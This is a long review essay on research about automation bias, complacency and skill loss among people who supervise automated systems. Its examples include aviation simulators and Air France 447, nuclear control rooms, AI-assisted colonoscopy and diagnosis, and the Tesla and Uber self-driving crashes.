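In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether people miss events that a computer fails to report, and whether they follow its recommendations when those are wrong. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft. Half had a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions, and half had only the instruments. The experimenters told the first group that the computer was very reliable but not perfect, and that the instruments were always right. When the computer failed to report an event, students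 who had it responded correctly about 59 percent of the time, compared with about 97 percent for students without it on the same events. When the computer's recommendation contradicted the instruments, students followed it more than half the time.

The first comparison shows that adding an imperfect monitor can make people worse at something they did almost perfectly without one, although it covers only events that the computer missed and so does not show whether the computer did more harm than good overall. A designer who expects the person and the machine to catch each other's mistakes, and multiplies their separate error rates, will overestimate how safe the pair is. If each alone misses 3 percent of events, multiplying gives 0.09 percent missed by both. But if the person misses 41 percent of the events that the machine misses, both miss 1.2 percent, more than ten times as many.

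Later researchers distinguished a person's response to an alarm (compliance) from their response to its silence (reliance). A machine that raises many false alarms reduces compliance, so people respond to its alarms slowly or ignore them. A machine that misses real problems reduces reliance, so people spend more time checking the raw data and have less time for their other work. Making an alarm more sensitive to avoid misses may therefore lead operators to disregard it.

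It is less clear that people defer to machines in particular. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) cites an experiment in which physicians read chest X-rays with advice labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human colleague. Under both labels, physicians who received inaccurate advice did roughly 40 percent worse than those who received accurate advice. At least in that setting, "automation bias" may be part of a more general tendency to defer to advice. Deferring to machines would still have greater consequences, because one faulty program can give the same wrong advice in thousands of places.

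### Complacency, bias or reasonable trust

A person who misses a machine's failure has not necessarily been complacent. Checking takes time, and some machines are so reliable that frequent checks would be wasteful. Suppose a check costs *c*, a missed error costs *L*, and the machine makes an error in a proportion *p* of cases. If a check always reveals the error, it is worth making when

*p* × *L* > *c*.

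If a check costs $1 of an employee's time and a missed error costs $500, checking every case is worthwhile when the machine makes an error in one case in 100, because each check saves $5 on average. When the machine makes an error in one case in 1,000, a check saves only 50 cents, less than it costs. An employee who never checks the second machine will miss all its errors but still trusts it reasonably, while never checking the first machine would be complacent. If a missed error cost $50,000, checking both machines would be worthwhile.

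Automation complacency therefore has to mean checking less than the real error rate warrants, and counting missed failures alone does not measure it. The Parasuraman experiments come close to showing complacency, since people had no good reason to stop looking when the automated routine missed 7 malfunctions every ten minutes. But the experimenters set no penalty for missing a malfunction, and they had told people to concentrate on the other tasks.

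Automation bias occurs when a person making a decision lets the machine's advice or silence take the place of other evidence. It often accompanies a failure to check the machine, since someone who has stopped checking has little except the advice to go on. But a person can also check carefully, see a reading that contradicts the machine, and still do what the machine recommends.

In 2008, J. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey measured complacency, or checking automation too little, separately from the error of following its wrong advice. Their 24 participants ran a simulated process plant with a computer that diagnosed faults. Participants had to open particular readings on the screen to verify a diagnosis, so the experimenters could compare what each person opened with what a full check required. The computer then gave a wrong diagnosis. Participants generally checked too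 little, and those who followed the wrong diagnosis had checked especially little. Complacency therefore made the error more likely, but many who had checked incompletely did not make it. Later experiments by Manzey's group found that some people followed wrong advice even after opening every reading they needed to refute it.

An extension of this method could distinguish reasonable trust, complacency and bias. The experimenters would tell participants what a check and a missed error cost, and give different groups machines with different error rates. Participants with reasonable trust would check less the more reliable their machine was, and about as often as the costs justified. Checking much less often than that would be complacency. On some trials, the experimenters would show participants the reading that contradicted the machine's advice and ask them to read it aloud before deciding.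 Anyone who still followed the wrong advice would be showing bias, which more frequent checking would not correct. To test whether the bias depended on the advice coming from a machine, the experimenters would give another group the same advice but present it as a colleague's.

Reading aloud would be better than tracking people's eyes, because people can look at something without taking it in. Shin recalls a study in which 83 percent of radiologists searching a chest scan for nodules failed to report a matchbox-sized image of a gorilla, although many had looked straight at it.

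### Does more automation make failures worse?

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each of which had compared at least two degrees of automation. They distinguished four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. In a hospital, for example, a machine might draw attention to a symptom, suggest a diagnosis, recommend a treatment, or give the drug through a pump. They counted a system as more automated if it did more of the work at a given stage or reached a later stage.

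Few of the original papers reported the size of their effects, so the team worked with rankings. They used Kendall's tau, which compares the order of two rankings. If *C* is the number of pairs of conditions in which the more automated one scored higher, and *D* the number in which it scored lower, then, leaving ties aside,

τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*).

An experiment with three degrees of automation has three pairs of degrees to compare. If performance improves with automation in all three pairs, τ is 1. If it improves in two and worsens in one, τ is 0.33. The averages across the experiments were as follows.

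| Measure | Experiments | Average τ with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation thus went with better performance while it worked and worse performance when people suddenly had to do without it. Wickens had named this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the taller a tree is, the harder it falls. The result for workload just missed the usual threshold of statistical significance, and the result for situation awareness barely met it.

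Endsley and Kiris had suggested that an intermediate level of automation might offer most of the benefit with few drawbacks. Onnasch and her colleagues found no such optimum, since each increase in automation seemed to add some risk. They did find an apparent boundary between machines that analyse information and machines that also select an action. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the average τ was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and her colleagues recommended keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever a bad takeover would have serious consequences.

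The tau of −0.90 is much weaker evidence than it looks. Only two of the six experiments had measured manual performance after a breakdown, and Onnasch and Manzey worked on both. Tau also reflects only the order of the conditions, not how far apart they are, so a small but statistically significant decline counts as much as a disastrous one. The meta-analysis supports the claim that the trade-off exists, but a designer can't use it to calculate how much an extra degree of automation would reduce safety. The participants in 14 of the 18 experiments were students.

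### Professional crews in a nuclear simulator

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect with licensed operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear plant's control room. Eight crews carried out realistic procedures with a computerised procedure system, which they used manually and at three degrees of automation. More automation neither reduced their workload nor made them worse at dealing with a failure. Their situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, contrary to the lumberjack effect. Jamieson and Skraaning had already argued that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so experiments on one would be a poor guide to the other.

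Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied with five objections in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" is degree of automation). Their main objection was that the experiment tested the wrong kind of failure. In the simulator, a valve in the plant did not close, but the procedure system kept working. An aid designed for managing faults should help people in that situation. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the aid itself fails or gives wrong instructions.

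They also criticised the measure of situation awareness. Operators had to say which plant variables were important, but an operator can know that a valve is important without knowing whether it is open. In self-ratings, the operators did report more out-of-the-loop problems at higher degrees of automation, and Wickens and colleagues thought Jamieson and Skraaning had given this too little weight. The other two objections were that eight crews were too few to prove the absence of an effect, and that the study did not measure routine performance for comparison with performance after a failure.

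The objection about the small number of crews has some force. When eight crews each work under two conditions, a standard test has an 80 percent chance of detecting the average difference between conditions only if that difference is somewhat larger than its typical variation from crew to crew, so the test would probably miss a moderate effect. But the small sample does not so easily explain the significant increase in situation awareness, so on that point the critics must rely on their doubts about the measure.

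In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning responded to all five objections and kept their conclusion. The argument resumed in 2024, when critics added that every scenario had involved a valve stuck open, so crews could hardly have been surprised after the first one. They also argued that people who have only a checklist to follow are unlikely to fall out of the loop. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that nobody has yet validated a measure of situation awareness well enough for process control, so the complaint about their measure would apply to any other.

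The two sides were partly measuring different things. More automation may help a crew when the plant fails and the automation works, but harm it when the automation fails. These cases can be hard to tell apart in practice. On the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, a faulty sensor fed false data to software that was running as written. Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, argue that operators care whether the automation still does its job and regard any loss of its support as a failure, whatever the cause.

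Accident records show that professionals do lose track of the situation. By one later count, 58 percent of the 26 automation-related aircraft accidents and incidents that Valerie Gawron listed in 2019 involved an out-of-the-loop or situation-awareness problem. Like Strauch's cases, these are all failures, so they cannot show whether more automation makes such problems more frequent. Findings on drivers also conflict. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that some studies find that partial automation leaves drivers with a poorly suited mental workload, while others find about the same workload as in manual driving.

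Most of the laboratory experiments have another weakness, which neither side in this dispute could remove. The automation fails at random, several times an hour. People often miss the first failure and catch later ones, so averaging over many failures overstates how well they would monitor a machine that fails once in several years. But controllers and pilots often learn in what circumstances a particular system fails, and watch it more closely then. Participants who see only random failures cannot learn this, which makes people look worse than they would be at work. Nobody knows which distortion is larger.

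### Remedies

Adaptive automation passes tasks back and forth between person and machine as demands change, a more elaborate version of the period of manual work that Bainbridge wanted in every shift. In a separate experiment in their 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues had 24 young adults work for ten minutes by hand, ten minutes with one of their three tasks automated, and ten minutes by hand again, repeating the cycle four times. A control group never had automation. Automating one task improved performance on others, although the benefit shrank with practice, and people did no worse when they returned to manual control. With only six people in each group and ten minutes of automation at a time, the experiment is weak evidence about how people would perform when they return to manual control after hours or months of automation.

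In 1996, Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tried the same remedy for missed failures. Participants supervised an automated engine display while doing two other tasks, and for the first 40 minutes they caught few of its failures. Some then ran the engine task by hand for ten minutes before the automation resumed. Afterwards, they caught significantly more failures than people whose engine task had stayed automated. Short periods of manual work can therefore restore attention as well as preserve skill, though the loss of skill over months or years is a separate question.

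Another remedy is to let people experience failures during training. In a study by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, participants who had this experience later checked the computer's diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only heard that it could be wrong, but they still did not check everything. None of the 18 experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis included such training, so its results may overstate the problem for operators who receive it. People who see too many failures in training may also check a reliable machine more than its error rate justifies.

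A third approach is to make people decide before they see the machine's advice. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, argue that designers of AI advice often automate the decision without meaning to, leaving the person to passively supervise the machine's analysis. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested ways to prevent this with 199 people, who chose ingredients to replace in meals with the help of a simulated AI. Some had to choose first and could then revise their choice, some had to wait for the advice, and some saw it only if they asked. Together these designs reduced people's acceptance of wrong advice more than explaining the advice did, but did not eliminate it. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped them most.

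Deciding before seeing the AI's advice can also make people too stubborn. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI system. Those who had to record a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. The procedure therefore helps only if people's own judgment is good enough when they disagree with the AI.

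A popular alternative has been to explain the machine's reasoning. Drawing on recent reviews, Naito (2026) reports in *Flow-by-Flow* that trust in AI is a major driver of automation bias and that explanations have often failed to reduce that bias. An explanation can help someone who uses it to look for mistakes, but a plausible one may also lead people to stop checking.

These remedies are harder to apply when a machine gets worse without any obvious sign. Tan and colleagues study this "silent reliability degradation", in which operators must infer the change from a few scattered errors while they work. Suppose a machine's error rate rises from 1 to 5 percent. Someone who checks 20 results has an 82 percent chance of finding no errors at the old rate and a 36 percent chance at the new one. After 100 checks, the chances are 37 percent and less than 1 percent. An operator who sensibly checked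 less while the machine was reliable may therefore take a long time to notice the decline.

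## Whether skills fade: pilots and doctors, 2009 to 2026

The experiments on monitoring and takeover lasted hours or days, so they could not show what happens to a skill that goes unused for years. Most evidence on that comes from aviation and, since 2025, from doctors who work with AI.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Strauch used the accident to show how alarms can overwhelm a crew, but others often cite it as a case of pilots who supposedly no longer knew how to fly by hand.

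According to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, the captain had just gone to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals then probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected. The aircraft also lost its normal protection against stalling, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up.

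| Time after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The less experienced copilot takes the controls and raises the nose |
| 11 seconds | The other copilot says that they have lost the speeds |
| 31 seconds | The speed display on the left side works again |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning starts to sound continuously; the pilot flying applies full thrust and keeps raising the nose |
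| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet per minute |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea |

The aircraft needed only moderate corrections, mainly to keep the wings level, but it climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute and lost speed. The second copilot several times asked his colleague to descend, who lowered the nose, but not enough. Neither of them mentioned the stall warning, which sounded continuously for 54 seconds, or called for the unreliable airspeed procedure, although both had practised it in a simulator within the previous six months.

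The copilots had probably never had the skill they needed, although this looks like a case of lost skill. They had no training at high altitude in either manual flying or the unreliable-airspeed procedure. They had practised stalls at around 10,000 feet, knowing that the warning was coming. At cruising altitude an aircraft flies much closer to a stall, so a much smaller mistake can cause one.

The cockpit also made the problem hard to understand. The crew got no message that the computers had rejected the airspeed readings. The flight director, a display that shows a pilot which way to steer, disappeared and then came back with an instruction to raise the nose. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning. Worse, the stall warning switched off whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so late in the fall, lowering the nose, which was the right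 thing to do, started the warning again, and raising it made the warning stop.

One crash is not enough evidence to tell whether pilots with more practice would have recovered. Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in cruise and stayed close to their flight path, but they too had often failed to apply the procedure, and some had dismissed the stall warning as false. Air France was already replacing the probes with a newer model, and had fitted the new ones to the first aircraft two days before the accident.

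BEA concluded more broadly that the industry had planned for such failures by assuming a crew would first steady the aircraft, then work out what was wrong, and then find the right procedure. Each step depends on the one before it, so a crew too startled to manage the first will probably not reach the others.

### What pilots keep and what they lose

Five years later, researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center included a similar fault in a test of working airline pilots. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots fly a simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, 73 percent of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, and all had learned to fly and navigate without one.

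Their hand flying was mostly intact. While approaching the airport area without autopilot or flight director, they missed 1 of 48 assigned courses, 7 of 48 speeds and 5 of 48 altitudes. With the autopilot on, they missed no courses, 4 speeds and 1 altitude. The differences were not statistically significant, although only two of the pilots said they practised flying this way even sometimes. Sixteen pilots are too few to rule out a moderate decline, and Casner and colleagues saw some rustiness.

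The pilots did much worse when navigating without the computer. Almost all of them could tune a radio beacon and fly to it, so they had not forgotten how to use the equipment. But 7 of the 16 misjudged the point where they had to break off the landing, 6 then flew the wrong heading, and 3 descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error of this kind. Their difficulty was keeping track of where the aircraft was and what came next, which Casner described to Inside Science as "flat-out intellectual work."

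The experimenters also secretly disabled the alerts that would have identified an airspeed fault, then blocked the simulator's airspeed system. All but one of the pilots followed the false readings until the control column shook to warn of a stall. Fourteen then lowered the nose, which the pilot of Air France 447 had not done, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots set off the warning between 4 and 13 times. All but one eventually identified the problem.

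These pilots had largely kept their feel for how far and when to adjust the controls, which Bainbridge had expected operators to lose. Their weaknesses were closer to her other worries, about recalling rarely used knowledge and keeping track of what the process is doing.

Casner and colleagues did not test the same pilots earlier in their careers, so they inferred the decline from the fact that all had once learned to navigate this way. They describe an older experiment that measured a decline directly. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer reported in 1971 that they had trained pilots to proficiency, kept them from flying for four months and then tested them again. The pilots' hand-eye skills lasted well, but their memory for procedures and their ability to keep track of the flight had deteriorated significantly.

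Pilots can still practise thinking while using automation if they follow along and check the computer's work. To find out which pilots did this, an experimenter asked them about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. Their minds had wandered 20 percent of the time with full automation, compared with 7 percent when they flew without autopilot or flight director. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76).

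Following the flight may help pilots keep their skills. But with 16 people, the true value of the first correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8, and weaker pilots may simply be more prone to both errors and distraction. Telling pilots to pay attention may not help much, because people are bad at monitoring machines that rarely fail.

Regulators have since made manual practice compulsory, mostly in simulators. BEA had recommended regular exercises in approaching and recovering from stalls by hand, including at high altitude. A 2013 rule from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which airlines had to meet by 2019, requires pilots to practise handling full stalls, slow flight and the loss of reliable airspeed every two years. European airlines have had to give comparable training since 2016. The FAA only gives advice for everyday flights, and its 2022 guidance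 encourages airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions are suitable.

This training addresses the handling errors of Air France 447 better than the errors in thinking that Casner's team found. A pilot who knows that today's session covers lost airspeed gets no practice in recognising it. In the NASA experiment, pilots who said they sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings did no better than the rest, possibly because airlines keep repeating a few familiar faults. A better test would use varied failures that only the trainer knows about in advance, as Bainbridge suggested.

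### Doctors with and without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera, mainly to find adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. Specialists judge one another by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI systems now mark suspicious spots on the doctor's screen during the examination. In a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials, these systems raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points.

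Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how the same doctors perform without the system. Four Polish centres introduced AI in late 2021 and switched it on or off depending on the day. The researchers compared 795 unassisted examinations from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after, excluding each centre's first 100 examinations after the change. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

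The doctors' unassisted adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 184 of the 648 later patients, but they found them in 145. The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true drop could be small or large.

A before-and-after comparison attributes to AI everything else that changed between the two periods. Some of those changes are measurable. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower detection, and more of them were men, which should raise it. The odds of finding an adenoma (patients with one divided by patients without) fell from 226/569 to 145/503, giving an odds ratio of

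(145 / 503) ÷ (226 / 569) = 0.73.

After Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age group and sex, the ratio was 0.69, so differences in the patients' age and sex do not explain the drop.

Other changes are harder to rule out. The reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of the patients. According to an expert reaction published by Science Media Centre Spain, the doctors may have been more hurried or tired, because the number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The true increase was probably larger, since the second figure omits those first 100 examinations at each centre. The later period also fell in winter, during a wave of Covid-19.

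Comparable centres that had not introduced AI would have helped to separate these causes. The estimated effect of AI would then be

(change at centres with AI) − (change at centres without AI).

If detection had also fallen by 4 points at the centres without AI, for example, AI would account for only 2 of the 6 points.

Even if AI caused the whole drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. The expert reaction included doubt that people with such long experience could lose it in three months. A change in attention seems to me a more plausible explanation for so fast a decline. Someone used to seeing a marker on the screen may search less thoroughly when it is off. Levartovsky and Kopylov, two gastroenterologists who wrote to the journal about the study, cited research on automation bias. The distinction matters because a reminder or a change of routine might restore attention quickly,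 whereas a lost skill needs retraining.

The harm to patients is also uncertain. Doctors found 0.062 advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per examination in the first period and 0.063 in the second. But these growths are rare, so the figures are compatible with a fall or a rise of nearly half.

### A longer study with a different result

Taishi Okumura and colleagues studied the same question at one Japanese centre from 2021 to 2023 and found no such decline. The centre installed AI in half of its examination rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms. The researchers then matched patients by propensity score, the estimated probability that a patient with given characteristics would be examined with AI. This matching makes the groups alike in the characteristics the researchers recorded, but not necessarily in others.

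According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors whose earlier detection rate was at least 25 percent kept improving in the examinations they did without AI. Those who started below 25 percent showed no significant change. Both groups found more with AI than without it.

| | Budzyń and colleagues | Okumura and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Centres | 4 in Poland | 1 in Japan |
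| Doctors | 19, all very experienced | 53 |
| Examinations | 1,443, all without AI | 4,712, with and without AI |
| Period | 6 months | 3 years |
| Who was examined with AI | Patients on certain days | Patients in certain rooms |
| Detection without AI | Fell by 6 points | Rose among high detectors; no significant change among low detectors |

The Japanese study is larger and ran for much longer, so a temporary rush of patients is less likely to have distorted it. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called the result "a reassuring signal". The improvement among high detectors is more impressive than it looks, because some doctors land in a high group partly by luck and their rates should fall a little afterwards.

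By the same reasoning, the low detectors should have improved a little by chance, so their flat result is less reassuring. The main problem is that deskilling is a change in doctors over time, and the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. Matching only makes the patients seen with and without AI comparable. The high detectors might have improved more without AI.

Differences in how often the doctors practised without AI probably do not explain why the studies conflict. The Polish doctors did 47 percent of their later examinations without AI, and the Japanese centre had AI in only half its rooms. Experience might explain some of the conflict, because doctors with decades of practice have less left to learn, so ordinary learning is less likely to hide a decline in their skills.

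In February 2026 Okumura and colleagues answered correspondence about their study in the journal *Endoscopy*. They maintained that detection had held up without evidence of deskilling, but agreed that readers should interpret this cautiously. They also wrote that the ultimate test is whether patients later develop or die of cancer, and that measuring this would take larger studies at several centres with much longer follow-up.

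The existing randomised trials do not settle whether using AI erodes doctors' skills, because they assign patients to an examination with or without AI and measure AI's effect during that examination. To measure deskilling, researchers would have to assign doctors, or whole centres, to work with or without AI for many months, and then have all of them work without it. Detecting a drop from 28 to 22 percent would take at least 800 unaided examinations in each group, and more in practice because examinations by the same doctor tend to have similar results.

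If AI does weaken doctors' unaided performance, trials that assign patients to care with or without AI may also overstate its benefit. The same doctors often work in both arms, so the AI arm would look better partly because those doctors had become worse at working without AI.

### Never learning the skill

Deskilling can also mean that people never acquire a skill. The copilots of Air France 447 are an example, at least for manual flying at high altitude. After a series of accidents and incidents, an internal Air France review found poor flying ability among some long-haul pilots and some pilots who had trained from scratch for an airline career.

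Casner and colleagues warned that their encouraging result on hand flying assumes that pilots mastered it early. If flying schools spend less time on basic handling, the next generation may not have the skill to begin with. Before-and-after studies cannot detect this problem, since a person who never had a skill shows no decline. To detect it, researchers have to compare people who trained with automation to people who trained without it.

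In a randomised experiment, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some of nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Students who used an ordinary chat interface did 48 percent better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17 percent worse on a later exam that everyone took unaided. A version that gave hints written with teachers' help, instead of answers, largely avoided this loss. The students had only a few sessions, and schoolwork differs from surgery, but the experiment shows that good performance with AI can hide weaker learning.

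The doctors in Japan with low detection rates fit this pattern. They had the most to learn and found more adenomas when AI was on, but after three years of work their detection rate without it had not improved significantly. They might not have improved even if they had never used AI.

### Does unaided skill matter if the machine is better?

Losing a skill does not always matter much. If AI diagnoses better than doctors, a hospital might reasonably accept that its doctors get worse at diagnosing without it, just as airlines accepted that pilots would no longer navigate by radio beacon every day.

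A study Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026 makes this a serious argument. Its system, MAI-DxO, asks questions and orders tests step by step before making a diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system was right in 83 percent of very hard simulated cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36 percent for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right in 80 percent and the physicians in 47 percent.

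The Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, adds that physicians without reference materials solved only 22 percent of the 304 hard cases. He also cites TechCrunch's objection that hospitals would normally send cases this difficult to specialists or a team, so the gap between the system and a good team is probably smaller. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that a simulation cannot establish whether patients would do better. Microsoft is working with a Boston hospital on a study with real patients. Still, the flaws in the comparison are not enough to dismiss a lead of 47 percentage points.

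It also changes what a doctor can usefully add. In 100 of the hard cases, the system is wrong in 17 and right in 83. Suppose the doctor corrects a share *c* of its errors and wrongly overturns a share *w* of its correct diagnoses. The doctor improves the result only if

17 × *c* > 83 × *w*.

A doctor who corrects a third of the system's errors but also overturns more than about 7 percent of its correct diagnoses does more harm than good. Doctors need to know when to doubt the system, which is a different skill from solving the case alone.

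Unaided skill and the ability to catch an AI system's mistakes seem to be connected. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced and very experienced readers were both correct about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, the very experienced readers were still correct about 45 percent of the time, compared with about 20 percent for the inexperienced ones. A hospital that lets unaided skill disappear may also lose the people who can catch the system's mistakes.

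Unaided skill matters most directly when the system is not there. How much depends on how often that happens. Suppose AI adds 8.1 points to the detection rate in colonoscopy when doctors use it, and the habit of using it costs them 6 points when they do not. If they use AI in a share *a* of examinations, the gain and the loss are equal when

8.1 × *a* = 6 × (1 − *a*),

which gives *a* = 0.43. Above that share, patients as a whole benefit even if the Polish result is entirely due to AI. If AI adds its 8.1 points to the weakened rate instead of the original one, the net gain with AI is only 2.1 points, and the break-even share rises to 74 percent. A centre that always uses AI would come out ahead either way. The doctors who should worry are those who move between hospitals with AI and hospitals without it.

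AI also depends on the information people give it. A colonoscopy system can mark only the growths that the doctor has brought into view, so it cannot find those a doctor misses by steering the camera carelessly. The Microsoft system received its findings from a written case, but on a ward somebody has to examine the patient and notice what is odd. On Air France 447, the autopilot disconnected because its airspeed readings had become unreliable, and the pilots had to fly without reliable readings too.

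Bainbridge's point about processes that can safely stop also applies to medicine. A clinic can postpone most routine colonoscopies if its AI system breaks down, so it needs far less unaided skill in reserve than an emergency department.

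## Self-driving cars and the people who keep them running, 2014 to 2026

A car at 70 miles an hour covers about 100 feet every second, even when nobody is watching the road. Carmakers have nevertheless given drivers much the same job as Bainbridge's plant operators, which is to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. Some companies have since removed the driver and now rely on people in distant offices. All of these companies also rely on workers who label the images from which the software learns to recognise what is on the road.

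The engineering body SAE International published its scale of driving automation in 2014, and regulators and carmakers now use it widely.

| Level | What the car does | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or brakes in an emergency, at most | Drive |
| 1 | Steers or controls its speed | Do the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls its speed | Watch the road constantly and be ready to take over |
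| 3 | Drives itself in certain conditions | Take over when the car asks |
| 4 | Drives itself in certain areas or conditions, and stops safely if something fails | Nothing, within those limits |
| 5 | Drives itself wherever a person could | Nothing |

The driver's job does not shrink steadily as the level of automation rises. At level 2 the driver has less to do but must watch both the road and the machine. At level 3 the driver no longer has to watch, but may have been reading just before having to take over.

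### Florida, 2016

On 7 May 2016, a truck turned left across the path of a Tesla Model S near Williston, Florida. The car drove under the truck's trailer, killing the car's driver, who was using Autopilot, a level 2 system. Investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found no sign in the car's data that its automation had detected the truck. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), Tesla had not designed the system to identify crossing traffic. Autopilot therefore did not slow the car, the collision warning gave no alert, and the automatic emergency brakes did not engage.

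The driver did not brake or steer either. He had last touched the controls 1 minute 51 seconds before the crash, when he raised the speed to 74 miles an hour, 9 above the limit. The two drivers could have seen each other from 1,132 feet away, which gave them up to 10.4 seconds to react. The truck was not blocking the road for all of that time, but the NTSB concluded that either driver could have prevented the crash. It found no evidence that the car's driver was using his phone or a laptop, although some of the devices were too damaged to examine fully, so nobody knows what he was looking at.

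Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip. The car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of those 37 minutes, about 1 percent. It displayed seven reminders to hold the wheel and followed six of them with a chime. He always responded before the second, more urgent chime.

Tesla told owners in its manual to use automatic steering only on roads with entry and exit ramps, but the driver could also turn it on elsewhere. The NTSB attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to give way and the car driver's overreliance on automation, and added that Autopilot's design had allowed him to disengage from driving for a long time. It recommended that carmakers make such systems unavailable outside the conditions they were designed for. The federal safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), found no defect in the car's crash-avoidance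 systems. Its investigators had learned that none of the manufacturers they contacted had designed emergency braking to respond to crossing traffic.

### Arizona, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo fitted with an experimental system that Uber intended to reach level 4. An Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat at the wheel to take over if the system failed. Uber required its test drivers to keep their hands hovering above the wheel and their foot above the brake.

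The NTSB reconstructed the last six seconds from the car's data and a camera pointed at Vasquez.

| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Still looking down |
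| 1.5 | Detects an unknown object partly in the lane and plans to steer around it | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | |
| 0.02 | | Turns the wheel, at 39 miles an hour |

Whenever the system reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions. Herzberg was crossing the road, but the system repeatedly treated her as a new object with no history of movement, so it predicted that she would stay where she was or travel along the next lane. Uber had also not programmed it to account for people crossing away from crosswalks, although its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and its test drivers had occasionally encountered such pedestrians.

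By the time the system predicted a collision, avoiding it would have required harder braking than Uber allowed the system to use. In that situation the system was designed to wait one second, in case the alarm was false or the driver took over. It didn't alert Vasquez during that second, because Uber assumed the driver would already have seen the danger.

An attentive driver probably would have. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, when Herzberg was in plain view about 243 feet ahead. From 44 miles an hour (64.5 feet per second), with the deceleration of 29.6 feet per second squared that police measured there, the stopping distance is

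*v*² / 2*a* = 64.5² / (2 × 29.6) ≈ 70 feet.

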